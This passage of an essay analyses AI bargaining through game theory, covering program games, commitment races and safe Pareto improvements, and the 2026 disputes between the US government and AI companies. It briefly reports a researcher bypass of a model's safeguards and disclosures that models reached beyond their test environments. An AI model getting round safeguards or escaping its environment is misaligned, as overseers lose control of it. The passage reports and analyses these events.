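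A middle power may prefer to side with a superpower, since its support will seldom decide who wins and it could lose access to the best systems if it refuses to choose a side. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes a scenario in which states commit fully to one superpower's AI in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. A middle power that does this is betting that the superpower will win without a catastrophic war, keep control of its AI, and still honour its promises when it no longer needs allies.

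Plan A would give some of these states a stronger position. Most would be little more than observers, but Kokotajlo suggests that a country such as Mongolia could demand part ownership of the data centres it hosted, or access to information about them. The plan would become harder to enforce if a third power caught up with the leaders. Davidson considers a case in which Europe catches up and places some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China. Neither superpower could then stop Europe alone, and the United States would have to trust China to destroy the data centres that only China could reach.

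## Bargaining between AI systems that can bind themselves

Governments and companies may let AI systems negotiate for them, as well as carry out threats in the way Tom Davidson suggested. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) expect AI systems to increasingly advise people or decide for them, including in dealings with others. DiGiovanni, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case outcomes of advanced AI, gives examples ranging from automated trading and lawsuits to diplomacy between national AI projects.

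AI systems might also make commitments that people cannot. Schelling's house buyer needed a contract with a third party because the seller could not see what he intended. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because a toddler can't bind herself to carry it out. An AI system might change its own code to force itself to follow a rule, and the other side might check the change with interpretability tools, which show how a model works internally. It could also delegate the bargaining to another AI whose instructions anyone can audit. Developers cannot yet reliably guarantee how advanced systems will behave, so the models below concern an ability that AI systems may gain.

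### Programs that read one another

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Suppose two AI projects in a prisoner's dilemma each submit a program that paces if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise. With the payoffs given earlier, both pace and get 3. A project that submitted anything else would face a racing rival and get at most 2, so neither gains by switching. Mutual pacing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the projects play only once and nobody enforces an agreement.

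Bargaining is harder because the parties disagree about which agreement is best. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants that must arrange a meeting. They prefer different times, and the meeting happens only if both choose the same one.

| | B chooses slot 1 | B chooses slot 2 | B chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
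| **A chooses slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A thinks that B will submit one of two programs. One always chooses slot 2. The other chooses slot 2 unless it faces a program that always chooses slot 1, in which case it gives in and chooses slot 1. If A always chooses slot 1, it gets 3 against the program that gives in and 0 against the one that doesn't. If A always chooses slot 2, it gets 1 for certain. A therefore does better by insisting on slot 1 if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will give in. If B reasons the same way, each insists on its preferred slot and they don't meet. Being able to read the other program doesn't help, because a program that always chooses the same slot ignores what it reads.

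### Two phases of bargaining

DiGiovanni's model of June 2026 starts from program games but lets the parties choose when to commit and what to learn before they do. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. The model divides their interaction at a time T, the first moment when each knows the single program the other has committed to.

After T, the programs bargain. Each reports its demand and its outside option, which is what it will do if talks fail, such as leave the resource alone or start a conflict. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob divide the resource. If they are incompatible, for example because Alice has locked in a demand for 50 per cent and Bob has locked in 70, each takes its outside option.

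The programs can respond to each other. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree, so Alice doesn't have to choose between making a rigid demand and giving in to whoever commits first.

Before T, Alice and Bob decide what to commit to, and when. They can make partial commitments, which narrow down which program they will use without settling on one. These let them bind themselves early on some points while they keep thinking about the rest. For example, Alice might promise never to accept less than half, or hand her later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular theory of rational choice. A developer might also put a rule of impartial bargaining into the published document that governs a system's behaviour.

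Alice and Bob can also open or close channels of information, such as a server that both trust to record commitments. Closing a channel can help Alice if, for example, she wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it. Bob might lock in a high demand in the meantime, hoping that she will see it and adapt. He has less reason to do so if she shows that she isn't looking. This is risky, since Bob may close his channel for the same reason.

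In the model, every commitment is fully credible and neither side has private information. Only two systems bargain at a time, so the model doesn't directly represent the value of a reputation with others. It also omits the developers' strategic choices, such as whether to train a system to be cooperative. DiGiovanni doesn't expect adding private information or weaker commitments to change which remedies look most promising.

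The absence of third parties may be a bigger gap. Kokotajlo observes that reputation usually matters more than the immediate stakes, since a child who hands over lunch money to one bully can expect more bullying. An AI system that negotiated with hundreds of companies would have a similar reason to stand firm, but also a reason to avoid becoming known for starting fights.

### Why they might still fail to agree

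Fearon explains war mainly by private information and promises that nobody can believe, but this model contains neither. In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni therefore asks why Alice and Bob would ever make incompatible demands. He considers three ways they might avoid doing so and argues that none is certain to work.

Suppose Alice and Bob are bargaining over the resource, and Alice registers her program on the trusted server. Bob could read it before choosing his own, then make a demand compatible with hers. But Alice can write her program to demand more if he has read it, and she has a reason to, since a bargainer who looks first is probably planning to adapt. Even if she couldn't write such a condition, she could wait until the server recorded that Bob had read her program, then commit to a high demand.

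Suppose Bob is sure he will get 30 if he looks. If he commits without looking, he thinks he has a 70 per cent chance of getting 50 and a 30 per cent chance of a conflict worth 0. Not looking is worth 35 on average (0.7 × 50), so he doesn't look. If a conflict would leave him with −20 instead of 0, not looking would be worth only 29 and he would look. The danger is therefore greatest with bargainers who would lose little from a conflict.

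Alice also does worse when Bob doesn't look, because she can expect only 35 instead of the 70 she would get if he did. She would do better to keep 60 and leave him 40 when he looks. But Bob can't see that offer without looking, so he has to decide based on what he expects to find. A separate promise about how she treats bargainers who look might help, if Bob could learn of it without being exposed to a higher demand.

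**Making demands conditional.** Bob could instead commit, without looking, to a program that demands 50 but falls back to 30 if this clashes with Alice's demand. Alice then has a reason to write a program that demands 70 whenever it recognizes such a program. Bob would end up with 30, the same as if he had looked, and may again prefer to risk a fixed demand of 50.

**Reasoning alike.** Under some theories of rational choice, an agent can treat its own decision as determining what a sufficiently similar agent will decide, or as strong evidence of it. If Alice and Bob were exact copies facing the same problem, each could choose a fair demand and expect the other to do the same. DiGiovanni replies that agents who share a theory of rational choice can still reach decisions in different ways, since they may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts.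 He argued in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that there is no strong reason to expect AI systems to become similar enough to settle on the same fair demands.

Two systems that want to be fair can still clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that bind themselves to punish bullies but use different rules to decide what counts as bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

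Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, are dividing 100 units of computing power, but Alice can use only 50. The Nash rule gives each of them 50, since 50 × 50 is the largest possible product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Alice 33 and Bob 67, so that each gets two-thirds of what it could use. If Alice follows the Nash rule and Bob follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, their demands add up to 117, and each thinks its own demand is fair and the other is bullying it.

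A common suggestion is to accept unfair demands only some of the time. If Alice thinks 50 is fair and Bob demands 67, she could accept with a probability just below 75 per cent. Bob would then get slightly less than 50 on average, so he would gain nothing by making the unfair demand. But if he sincerely believes that 67 is fair, or has already locked in his demand, they will still end up in conflict at least a quarter of the time.

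### Commitment races

In 2019, Kokotajlo described a related danger with agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation arose. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will themselves give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. In a game of chicken between two of them, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Each therefore wants to commit as early as possible, before it has thought carefully about what it is committing to.

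Two AI systems that commit before either learns what the other has done may lock in incompatible demands, as companies A and B did when each insisted on 6 of the 10 available. This could happen because each system needs time to verify the other's commitment, according to DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026).

One objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo replies that AI systems could bind themselves more easily and credibly than people can, and that some would be harder to retaliate against. People also do sometimes carry out such threats, especially where no government can stop them. He was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but thought the stakes high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

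DiGiovanni's account differs from Kokotajlo's mainly in what causes the clash. A commitment race encourages haste, so the systems may bind themselves before they are wise enough to choose well. In the server example, Bob can think as long as he likes and still prefer not to know Alice's demand. The accounts overlap, because Kokotajlo says that coming "first" depends on what each agent has learned when it commits, not on the clock. They still suggest different remedies, since a compulsory waiting period would give the systems time to foresee an obvious disaster but would not remove Bob's reason to avoid learning Alice's demand.

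### Agreeing to make a clash less harmful

Parties that can't prevent a clash may still be able to reduce the damage from it. One way to do this is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how they bargain that is certain to leave each of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) proposed the idea for people who send representatives to play a game for them and can agree to change the representatives' instructions in this way.

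In the earlier example of preventive war, fighting over the disputed territory was worth 0.4 to each side, and drawing lots with the same odds was worth 0.5. The problem Powell raised was that the loser of the lottery could still go to war. AI systems that can bind themselves could rule this out. Each would make the same demands as before, but if the demands clashed, both would accept the result of the lottery. They wouldn't have to agree on a fair division of the territory.

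Such a program is called a renegotiation program. It offers the lottery only if the other program also renegotiates and both propose the same substitute for war. This protects it from the trick that defeated Bob's conditional demand. The lottery replaces only a clash that would have happened anyway, so a program that raises its demand to exploit the offer becomes ineligible for it.

The main weakness is that people who expect a safety net may take more risks. Suppose Alice and Bob replace their conflict, worth 0 to each, with an outcome worth 20 to each. If Bob still demands 50, both now expect 41 instead of 35. But suppose a demand for 70 would succeed 45 per cent of the time. Without the safety net, demanding 70 would be worth 31.5 to Bob, so he would rather demand 50. With the safety net, demanding 70 is worth 42.5, so he does that instead. Alice then expects only 24.5, less than the 35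 she could expect without the safety net.

Alice might therefore take part only if Bob's demand doesn't depend on whether she does, a condition DiGiovanni calls participation independence. But Bob's program could meet this condition by demanding 70 either way, even if he chose it because he expected her to take part. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires Bob to demand what he would have demanded if he had known in advance that she would refuse. It is still unclear which condition Alice should insist on, and developers would find the stricter one harder to meet.

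The parties may also disagree about which substitute for conflict to use, which recreates the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each program announces a set of substitutes it would accept. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each party will be willing to fall back at least to the point where each gets what it would get from its worst efficient agreement. An agreement is efficient if no party could do better without another doing worse. A party that provokes a clash gets no more at this point than it could have had by giving in, so the offer doesn't reward aggression.

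In the meeting example, each efficient agreement gives one assistant 3 and the other 1. Each assistant is therefore guaranteed at least 1, which both can get by meeting in slot 3. The guarantee is weaker when the parties divide 100, because it is also efficient for one side to get everything and the other 0. A guarantee of 0 is better for Alice and Bob than a war that leaves each with −20, but no better than a conflict worth 0.

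The proof assumes that each party is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni acknowledges that a system might check whether its counterpart uses programs willing to renegotiate and bargain harder if it does. Another obstacle, mentioned in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 *Research* list, is that a party may refuse to take part in order to appear aggressive.

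These programs also have to verify how the other program would have behaved in a different situation, which may be much harder than checking what it did. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that the parties can check afterwards from how the game was played. The usual proofs in this field require other assumptions, for example that representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way.

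DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems will probably find and use safe Pareto improvements without help. He worries that an early system or its developers might rule them out by accident, for instance by locking in an unconditional promise to fight.

### "Bargaining power" as shorthand

DiGiovanni finds "bargaining power" a useful shorthand but warns against drawing conclusions from the phrase, much as the LessWrong commenter objected to "power" in 2021. The phrase suggests that anything that makes conflict less harmful must reduce someone's bargaining power. The lottery is a counterexample if both sides keep the same territorial demands, because each then gains 0.1.

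He has the same doubt about saying that Bob "reasons as if he moves first". Learning that Alice would accept a lottery is different from learning what she demands, so even if responding to an offer of a safe Pareto improvement counts as moving second, that alone doesn't show that Bob should ignore every such offer. To show that, one would have to explain how Alice's program would treat Bob differently if he considered the offer, and why that would leave him worse off.

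### Predicting behaviour without equilibrium

When both assistants insist on their own slots, they are not in a Nash equilibrium, because either would have done better by accepting the other's. DiGiovanni and colleagues use a weaker condition called subjective equilibrium, in which each party's program is best given its beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

*Taboo "equilibrium"* recommends that researchers ask what beliefs AI bargainers would plausibly have about each other, instead of starting from equilibrium. Its main argument follows from the example with the server. For Bob's program to be the best reply to Alice's actual program, he would usually need to know a good deal about hers, but he has a reason not to find out before he commits. DiGiovanni knows of no standard justification for predicting Nash equilibrium that takes this incentive into account. Bayesian Nash equilibrium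 doesn't fully solve the problem, because it allows the parties to be unsure of each other's private information but still assumes that each replies correctly to how the other would act on that information.

One reply is that AI systems could learn from experience. Game theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, rational players who keep learning about each other end up close to equilibrium. DiGiovanni objects that another system's past choices depended on beliefs it has since revised, and may have involved much lower stakes. It would be unclear how to extrapolate from those choices to a dispute between national AI projects. The reply seems stronger for routine contracts, where AI systems might negotiate thousands of similar deals.

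Others expect rational agents to predict each other by examining their own reasoning. DiGiovanni thinks it more likely that agents will form several clusters of similar agents, and that only those in the same cluster will predict each other well. If most negotiators were copies of a few leading models, two of them might often belong to the same cluster, but they could still have different instructions and evidence. Rival states might also use different models. In response to the claim that equilibrium describes behaviour well in practice, DiGiovanni points out that people often depart from it even in simple games, as they did in the first experiment on the prisoner's dilemma.

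A harder objection is that a theory without equilibrium may predict very little. In the meeting example, A should insist if it thinks the chance of B giving in is above one third, and give in if it thinks the chance is lower. Without evidence about A's beliefs, either choice could be rational. DiGiovanni admits that it is hard to work out what agents will believe, but suggests looking at which agreements stand out as obvious and at the kinds of belief that training or competition would favour.

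Equilibrium analysis doesn't predict a single outcome in this example either. Meeting in any of the three slots is an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, each assistant chooses its own favourite slot three-quarters of the time and the other's favourite the rest of the time, so they fail to meet 62.5 per cent of the time. To predict which equilibrium will occur, we again need evidence about what each assistant expects.

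Equilibrium analysis is still useful for advising, for example, someone who is choosing a bargaining program for both sides to adopt. It is much less reliable for predicting what two separately developed systems will do in a single high-stakes negotiation, when each may prefer to commit before learning the other's demand.

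## Bargaining between companies and governments in 2026

People still do most of the bargaining over AI, and they cannot bind themselves as firmly as the programs just described. In 2026 the US government clashed with American AI companies, one company slowed its work, and the United States tightened its export rules while China proposed new ones. These events test the models only roughly, because the parties negotiated mostly in private and often gave different accounts afterwards.

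### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Early in the year, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before. Just Security dates the designation to February, while Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* dates it to March. Anthropic sued to overturn the designation, and the two sides were still in court in August, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

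The Pentagon and Anthropic both had acceptable outside options. The Pentagon could buy from OpenAI, which signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. Anthropic could keep selling to other customers while the dispute was in court.

The government then made compromise harder for itself. On 5 June a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An official who follows the directive can no longer accept Anthropic's limits, much as Schelling's house buyer could no longer pay more than $16,000. Other companies also learned that they could lose government contracts if they asked for similar limits.

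It is unclear how binding the directive is. Chatham House also mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency (NSA) use the company's Mythos model in cyber operations. The two sides may disagree about only some uses, in which case they can keep working together on the rest.

### How Anthropic came to withdraw two models

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. In an earlier draft the period was reportedly 90 days, and companies lobbied to shorten it. Trump had also delayed the order, saying he did not want to threaten America's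 lead over China, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts.

The order states that its section on new models does not authorize mandatory licensing. But another clause preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Officials tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and sent an export control letter when that failed, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Anthropic says nobody told it why it should pause.

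The letter, sent on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Lawfare describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the bypass unlocked the more advanced model's full cyberattack abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and reported that they could find the same software flaws and that all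 of them could produce the one working attack Fable had demonstrated.

In Fearon's theory, a disagreement like this can come from private information or from honest mistakes about something complicated. Both seem possible here, since officials may have had intelligence they could not share and nobody had an agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was. After the dispute, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed a measure that scores how much ability a bypass adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it.

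Anthropic's main alternative to a deal was to sue. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the export regulations fit the case. But a strong legal case may be little help in bargaining if the court is slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each week without the models costs the company 2 and that accepting the government's terms would cost 15. A 20-week lawsuit would cost 40 in lost business even if the company was certain to win, so it would do better to settle. If the court could rule in two weeks and the company had an even chance of winning, suing would cost 11.5 on average (4 for the wait, plus half of 15), so the company would sue first and accept the terms only if it lost.

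This may be why Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court but settled with the Commerce Department. It could wait for a ruling on the supply chain label because its best models were still on sale, but it could not wait in the Commerce dispute, when they were switched off. Bove adds that the company had recently filed for a stock market listing, which open hostility with the government could have disrupted.

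The government also had reasons to settle. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would be less willing to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could turn it off. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called this ability a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI.

Talks on 15 June ended without agreement. On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government early access to important new models, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and staff and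 computing power for joint research.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) points out that a voluntary framework could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. After the dispute, Anthropic could no longer easily decline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could bring the controls back if the company broke its commitments. But the government may have gained less than it seems, because Anthropic had already been letting officials test its models before release for nearly two years, and its account of the deal mixes old commitments with new ones.

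### Whether the order was a threat

A threat has to reach its target before the target decides. According to published accounts, officials asked Anthropic to pause and it refused, but the accounts do not establish whether anyone warned the company about export controls. If nobody did, the June order was a penalty for refusing and could affect only later decisions. Lutnick's letter is a threat in Schelling's sense because it states what Anthropic must do and what may happen otherwise. The government would lose foreign customers by using the controls again, but it has shown that it will accept that loss.

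How well the threat works also depends on why the government first used the controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* treats the controls as part of the feud over military use. If that is right, other companies would learn to stay on good terms with the administration but would learn little about which safeguards they need. They would also have less reason to comply, since they might be penalized anyway.

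Two facts suggest that the feud does not fully explain the controls. The government lifted them after Anthropic changed its safeguards. Within two weeks of imposing them, it also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such feud, to hold back a model. But it treated OpenAI differently, making a request instead of imposing controls, and doing so before the model's release.

### OpenAI's limited release

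The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Officials had already seen what the model could do, and a source said they intervened because its abilities were "Mythos-like". OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave access to around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). On 8 July, news came that the government had approved a broad launch.

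OpenAI lost about 12 days by complying, while the Commerce Department kept its controls on Anthropic for 18. If days off the market were the only harm, complying was the better choice only if OpenAI put the chance of a similar order, if it refused, above two-thirds (12/18). But withdrawing a product that customers already rely on does more damage than launching it late. If each day of withdrawal does twice as much damage as a day of delay, the threshold falls to one-third (12/36). OpenAI also had no assurance that a second set of controls would end as quickly as the first.

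The Center for American Progress calls the treatment of Anthropic an implicit threat to every company with a new frontier model and is certain that OpenAI took note. OpenAI probably did, but that does not prove it would otherwise have refused. Axios reported that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI may have wanted the government's goodwill anyway.

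OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives another reason, that a limited preview was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". The company added this kind of process should not become the long-term default. A party that makes a concession has reason to call it an exception, because the other side may otherwise expect it every time.

The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who has seen it. A company that doesn't know whether its models are covered may consult officials about every release. That gives the government more influence than a published rule would, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials treat competitors alike. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’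 in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order rests on broad discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the accord's title does not refer only to AI far beyond human ability.

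The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including whether they break into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

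The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, so the accord addresses a real problem.

The accord has no legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. A company could have signed it just as readily while intending to ignore it, so a signature is little evidence of a company's intentions. The outside audits could be more informative, but they go to the company's own board, so a rival that wanted to know whether Anthropic or OpenAI was cutting corners would not necessarily learn anything from them.

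The companies had little to lose by signing the accord and possibly a lot to lose by refusing, since the government had already shown how it could treat a company that turned down a request. The accord also mentions that laws or regulations may follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the accord makes self-regulation Washington's response to the recent safety failures. The companies may therefore have offered some self-discipline in the hope of avoiding stricter rules, though the accord does not promise this. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself.

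None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord could make a race somewhat safer, but it does not call for anyone to leave the race.

### Anthropic slows down

Basu calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company would continue smaller experiments and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

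If only one company delays, dangerous capabilities may arrive at nearly the same time as they otherwise would. Suppose Anthropic would have reached some dangerous capability ten days before its nearest rival. If the rival does not slow down, a six-week delay by Anthropic postpones that capability by only ten days, because the rival reaches it first. If Anthropic was not in the lead, its delay may not postpone the capability at all.

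The delay has another possible benefit that a count of days doesn't include. In the 2013 race model, the risk depends on how safe the winner is, so six weeks of security work would reduce the risk if Anthropic used the time well and won. But the delay could also make it more likely that a less careful company overtakes Anthropic and wins.

The delay would matter much more if others joined in. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies, a leader slows down because it expects its rival to do the same after catching up. Anthropic gave security and alignment as its reasons for the delay, and it loses as much from the delay whatever its rivals do. The delay may encourage rivals to pause too, but they face no penalty for continuing, and Anthropic hasn't promised to pause for longer if they stop.

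Rivals would also struggle to check the announcement, because they can see whether Anthropic releases a model but not whether it has started training one. A stock market listing could make the announcement more believable, because a company that misleads investors may be taken to court. An outside evaluator with access to the company's computing records would provide better evidence.

Critics often object that slowing down AI development protects the companies already in front. This objection is more serious for a rule that binds every company. It doesn't apply to a leading company that slows down alone, because that company gives up part of its lead. Suppose the leader's capability is 10, the follower's is 8, and each normally gains 4 a year. If a rule stops both from advancing for a year, the follower is still half a year behind at the end, and the leader has had an extra year of sales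 as the most capable developer. If the rule stops only companies that have reached 10, the follower catches up in six months.

A pause can therefore protect incumbents or help their competitors, depending on whom it stops. The same is true of safety requirements with a fixed cost. Four layers of control are a small expense for Google but could be a large one for a new company, although few new companies train models advanced enough to fall under the accord. A company may gain from a rule it proposes and still be right about the danger, so it is better to judge the rule by its terms than by the company's motives.

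### Chips and export rules between the United States and China

American export controls had long kept the best AI chips out of China, but Chinese companies could still use them remotely in data centres elsewhere. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this by requiring a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

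The rule is not a threat, because the United States has already acted. It could still become a bargaining chip, something a party holds partly so that it can trade it away. Whether that works depends on what the rule is worth to each side. Suppose it makes China worse off by 30 and the United States better off by 20. If the United States ended the rule in return for a Chinese concession worth 25 to both sides, each would gain 5. But if American leaders see a race in which they gain whatever China loses, the rule is worth 30 to them too, and no trade would benefit both sides.

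American chipmakers and data centre owners lose business under the rule, which makes it less valuable to the United States and leaves more room for a deal. Once Chinese companies had used the chips to train better models, the United States could not take those models back. It would therefore want a concession from China that was equally hard to reverse, which would be difficult to find.

China had proposed its own export controls, covering 23 AI technologies, on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft restricts deploying certain models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that companies have already published as open source is exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

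A government can use a draft as a bargaining chip because it can soften the draft without appearing to retreat. This draft seems to be a weak one, since its exemptions leave foreign users with much of what they have now. It would affect Chinese companies more, because they would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad. The draft may therefore strengthen Beijing's control over its own developers more than its position against Washington.

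Cooperation has produced fewer concrete results. Trump said in May that he and President Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, including in biological, nuclear and cyber matters, according to *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article from an advocacy group that supports the initiative. The article does not report that either president committed his country to anything.

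The disputed moves can be sorted by whether they depend on what the other side does.

| Move | What it depends on | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Directive to end contracts with companies that limit use | Whether a company insists on limits | Threat |
| Right to bring back controls on Anthropic | Whether Anthropic keeps its commitments | Threat |
| White House Accord | Nothing enforceable | Neither: a promise without a penalty |
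| Anthropic's training delay | Nothing that rivals do | Neither: restraint by one company |
| US rule on remote use of chips | Nothing yet | Possible bargaining chip |
| China's draft export controls | Nothing yet | Weak bargaining chip at most |

### What the models would have predicted

A race model would have predicted the American chip rule. In the models of two states choosing whether to race or pause, a larger lead raises a state's chance of winning, and a state can widen its lead by slowing its rival. Trump's reason for delaying the executive order, to stay ahead of China, follows the same logic. A deterrence model would have predicted that OpenAI would comply soon after the government showed what it could do to Anthropic.

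Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not slow down unless its rivals' choices depended on its own. But a pause of a few weeks sets a company back only slightly in a race that may last years, and Anthropic may value its reputation or its own safety enough to accept that. A delay of a year would be much stronger evidence against the prisoner's dilemma model.

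No race model would have predicted that the United States would take its own most capable AI models off the market. The race-or-pause models treat each state as a single player that directs its companies, so they cannot represent a dispute between a state and a company. The June order stopped people from using the AI models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones, so it is not a clear case of a state choosing to pause. Chatham House points out that restrictions just before release do not slow frontier development. A race model with only one variable for speed cannot represent a government that limits releases while encouraging development.

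Parties that a two-player model would omit also affected the result. Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, produced the report that set off the dispute. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it within days because of an order unrelated to its own conduct. Like the neighbours of the data centre in the earlier example, it was harmed by a bargain between others.

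The American government was the least predictable of all. Within ten days it said there was no licensing requirement and then used another law to much the same effect. Anthropic could not have worked out which of these to expect just from knowing that Washington wanted to beat China. It would have needed to know which officials were worried, what Amazon had told them and which legal powers they were prepared to use.

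## What the models share, where they differ and what they leave out

The table below compares six models from the earlier sections. The "2013 race" is Armstrong and colleagues' model, "pacing" is the two-company model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and "race or pause" is the two-state model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. "Preventive war" is Powell's model of a rival that is about to become stronger. The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage came without a formal model, so its column uses the earlier numerical example. The last column is DiGiovanni's model of AI systems that can make binding commitments.

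| | 2013 race | Pacing | Race or pause | Preventive war | Sabotage | AI bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actors** | Any number of teams | Two companies | Two states | Two states | Two states | Two AI systems |
| **What they contest** | Being first | Profits | Being first | A prize such as territory | Dominance through AI | Any resource |
| **Result without agreement** | A race | Both may race | One or both may race | War | A bid for dominance, or an attack on it | Whatever each program does when demands clash |
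| **Who observes what** | No capabilities, one's own, or everyone's | The rival's progress, at once or late | The size of the gap | Everything | The rival's project, with errors | The other's program, for a party that looks |
| **Ability to commit** | None | None | None | None | None, so a threat must be worth carrying out | Complete |
| **Change over time** | None | Continuous | None | One side grows stronger | The project nears success | Before and after both commit |
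| **Shared risk** | Disaster from the winner's AI | Disaster above a safety threshold | Disaster from the winner's AI | The costs of war | A wider war | A costly conflict |
| **Beliefs about others' beliefs** | Correct by assumption | Correct by assumption | Correct by assumption | Correct by assumption | Where the rival draws its line | Central, and possibly wrong |

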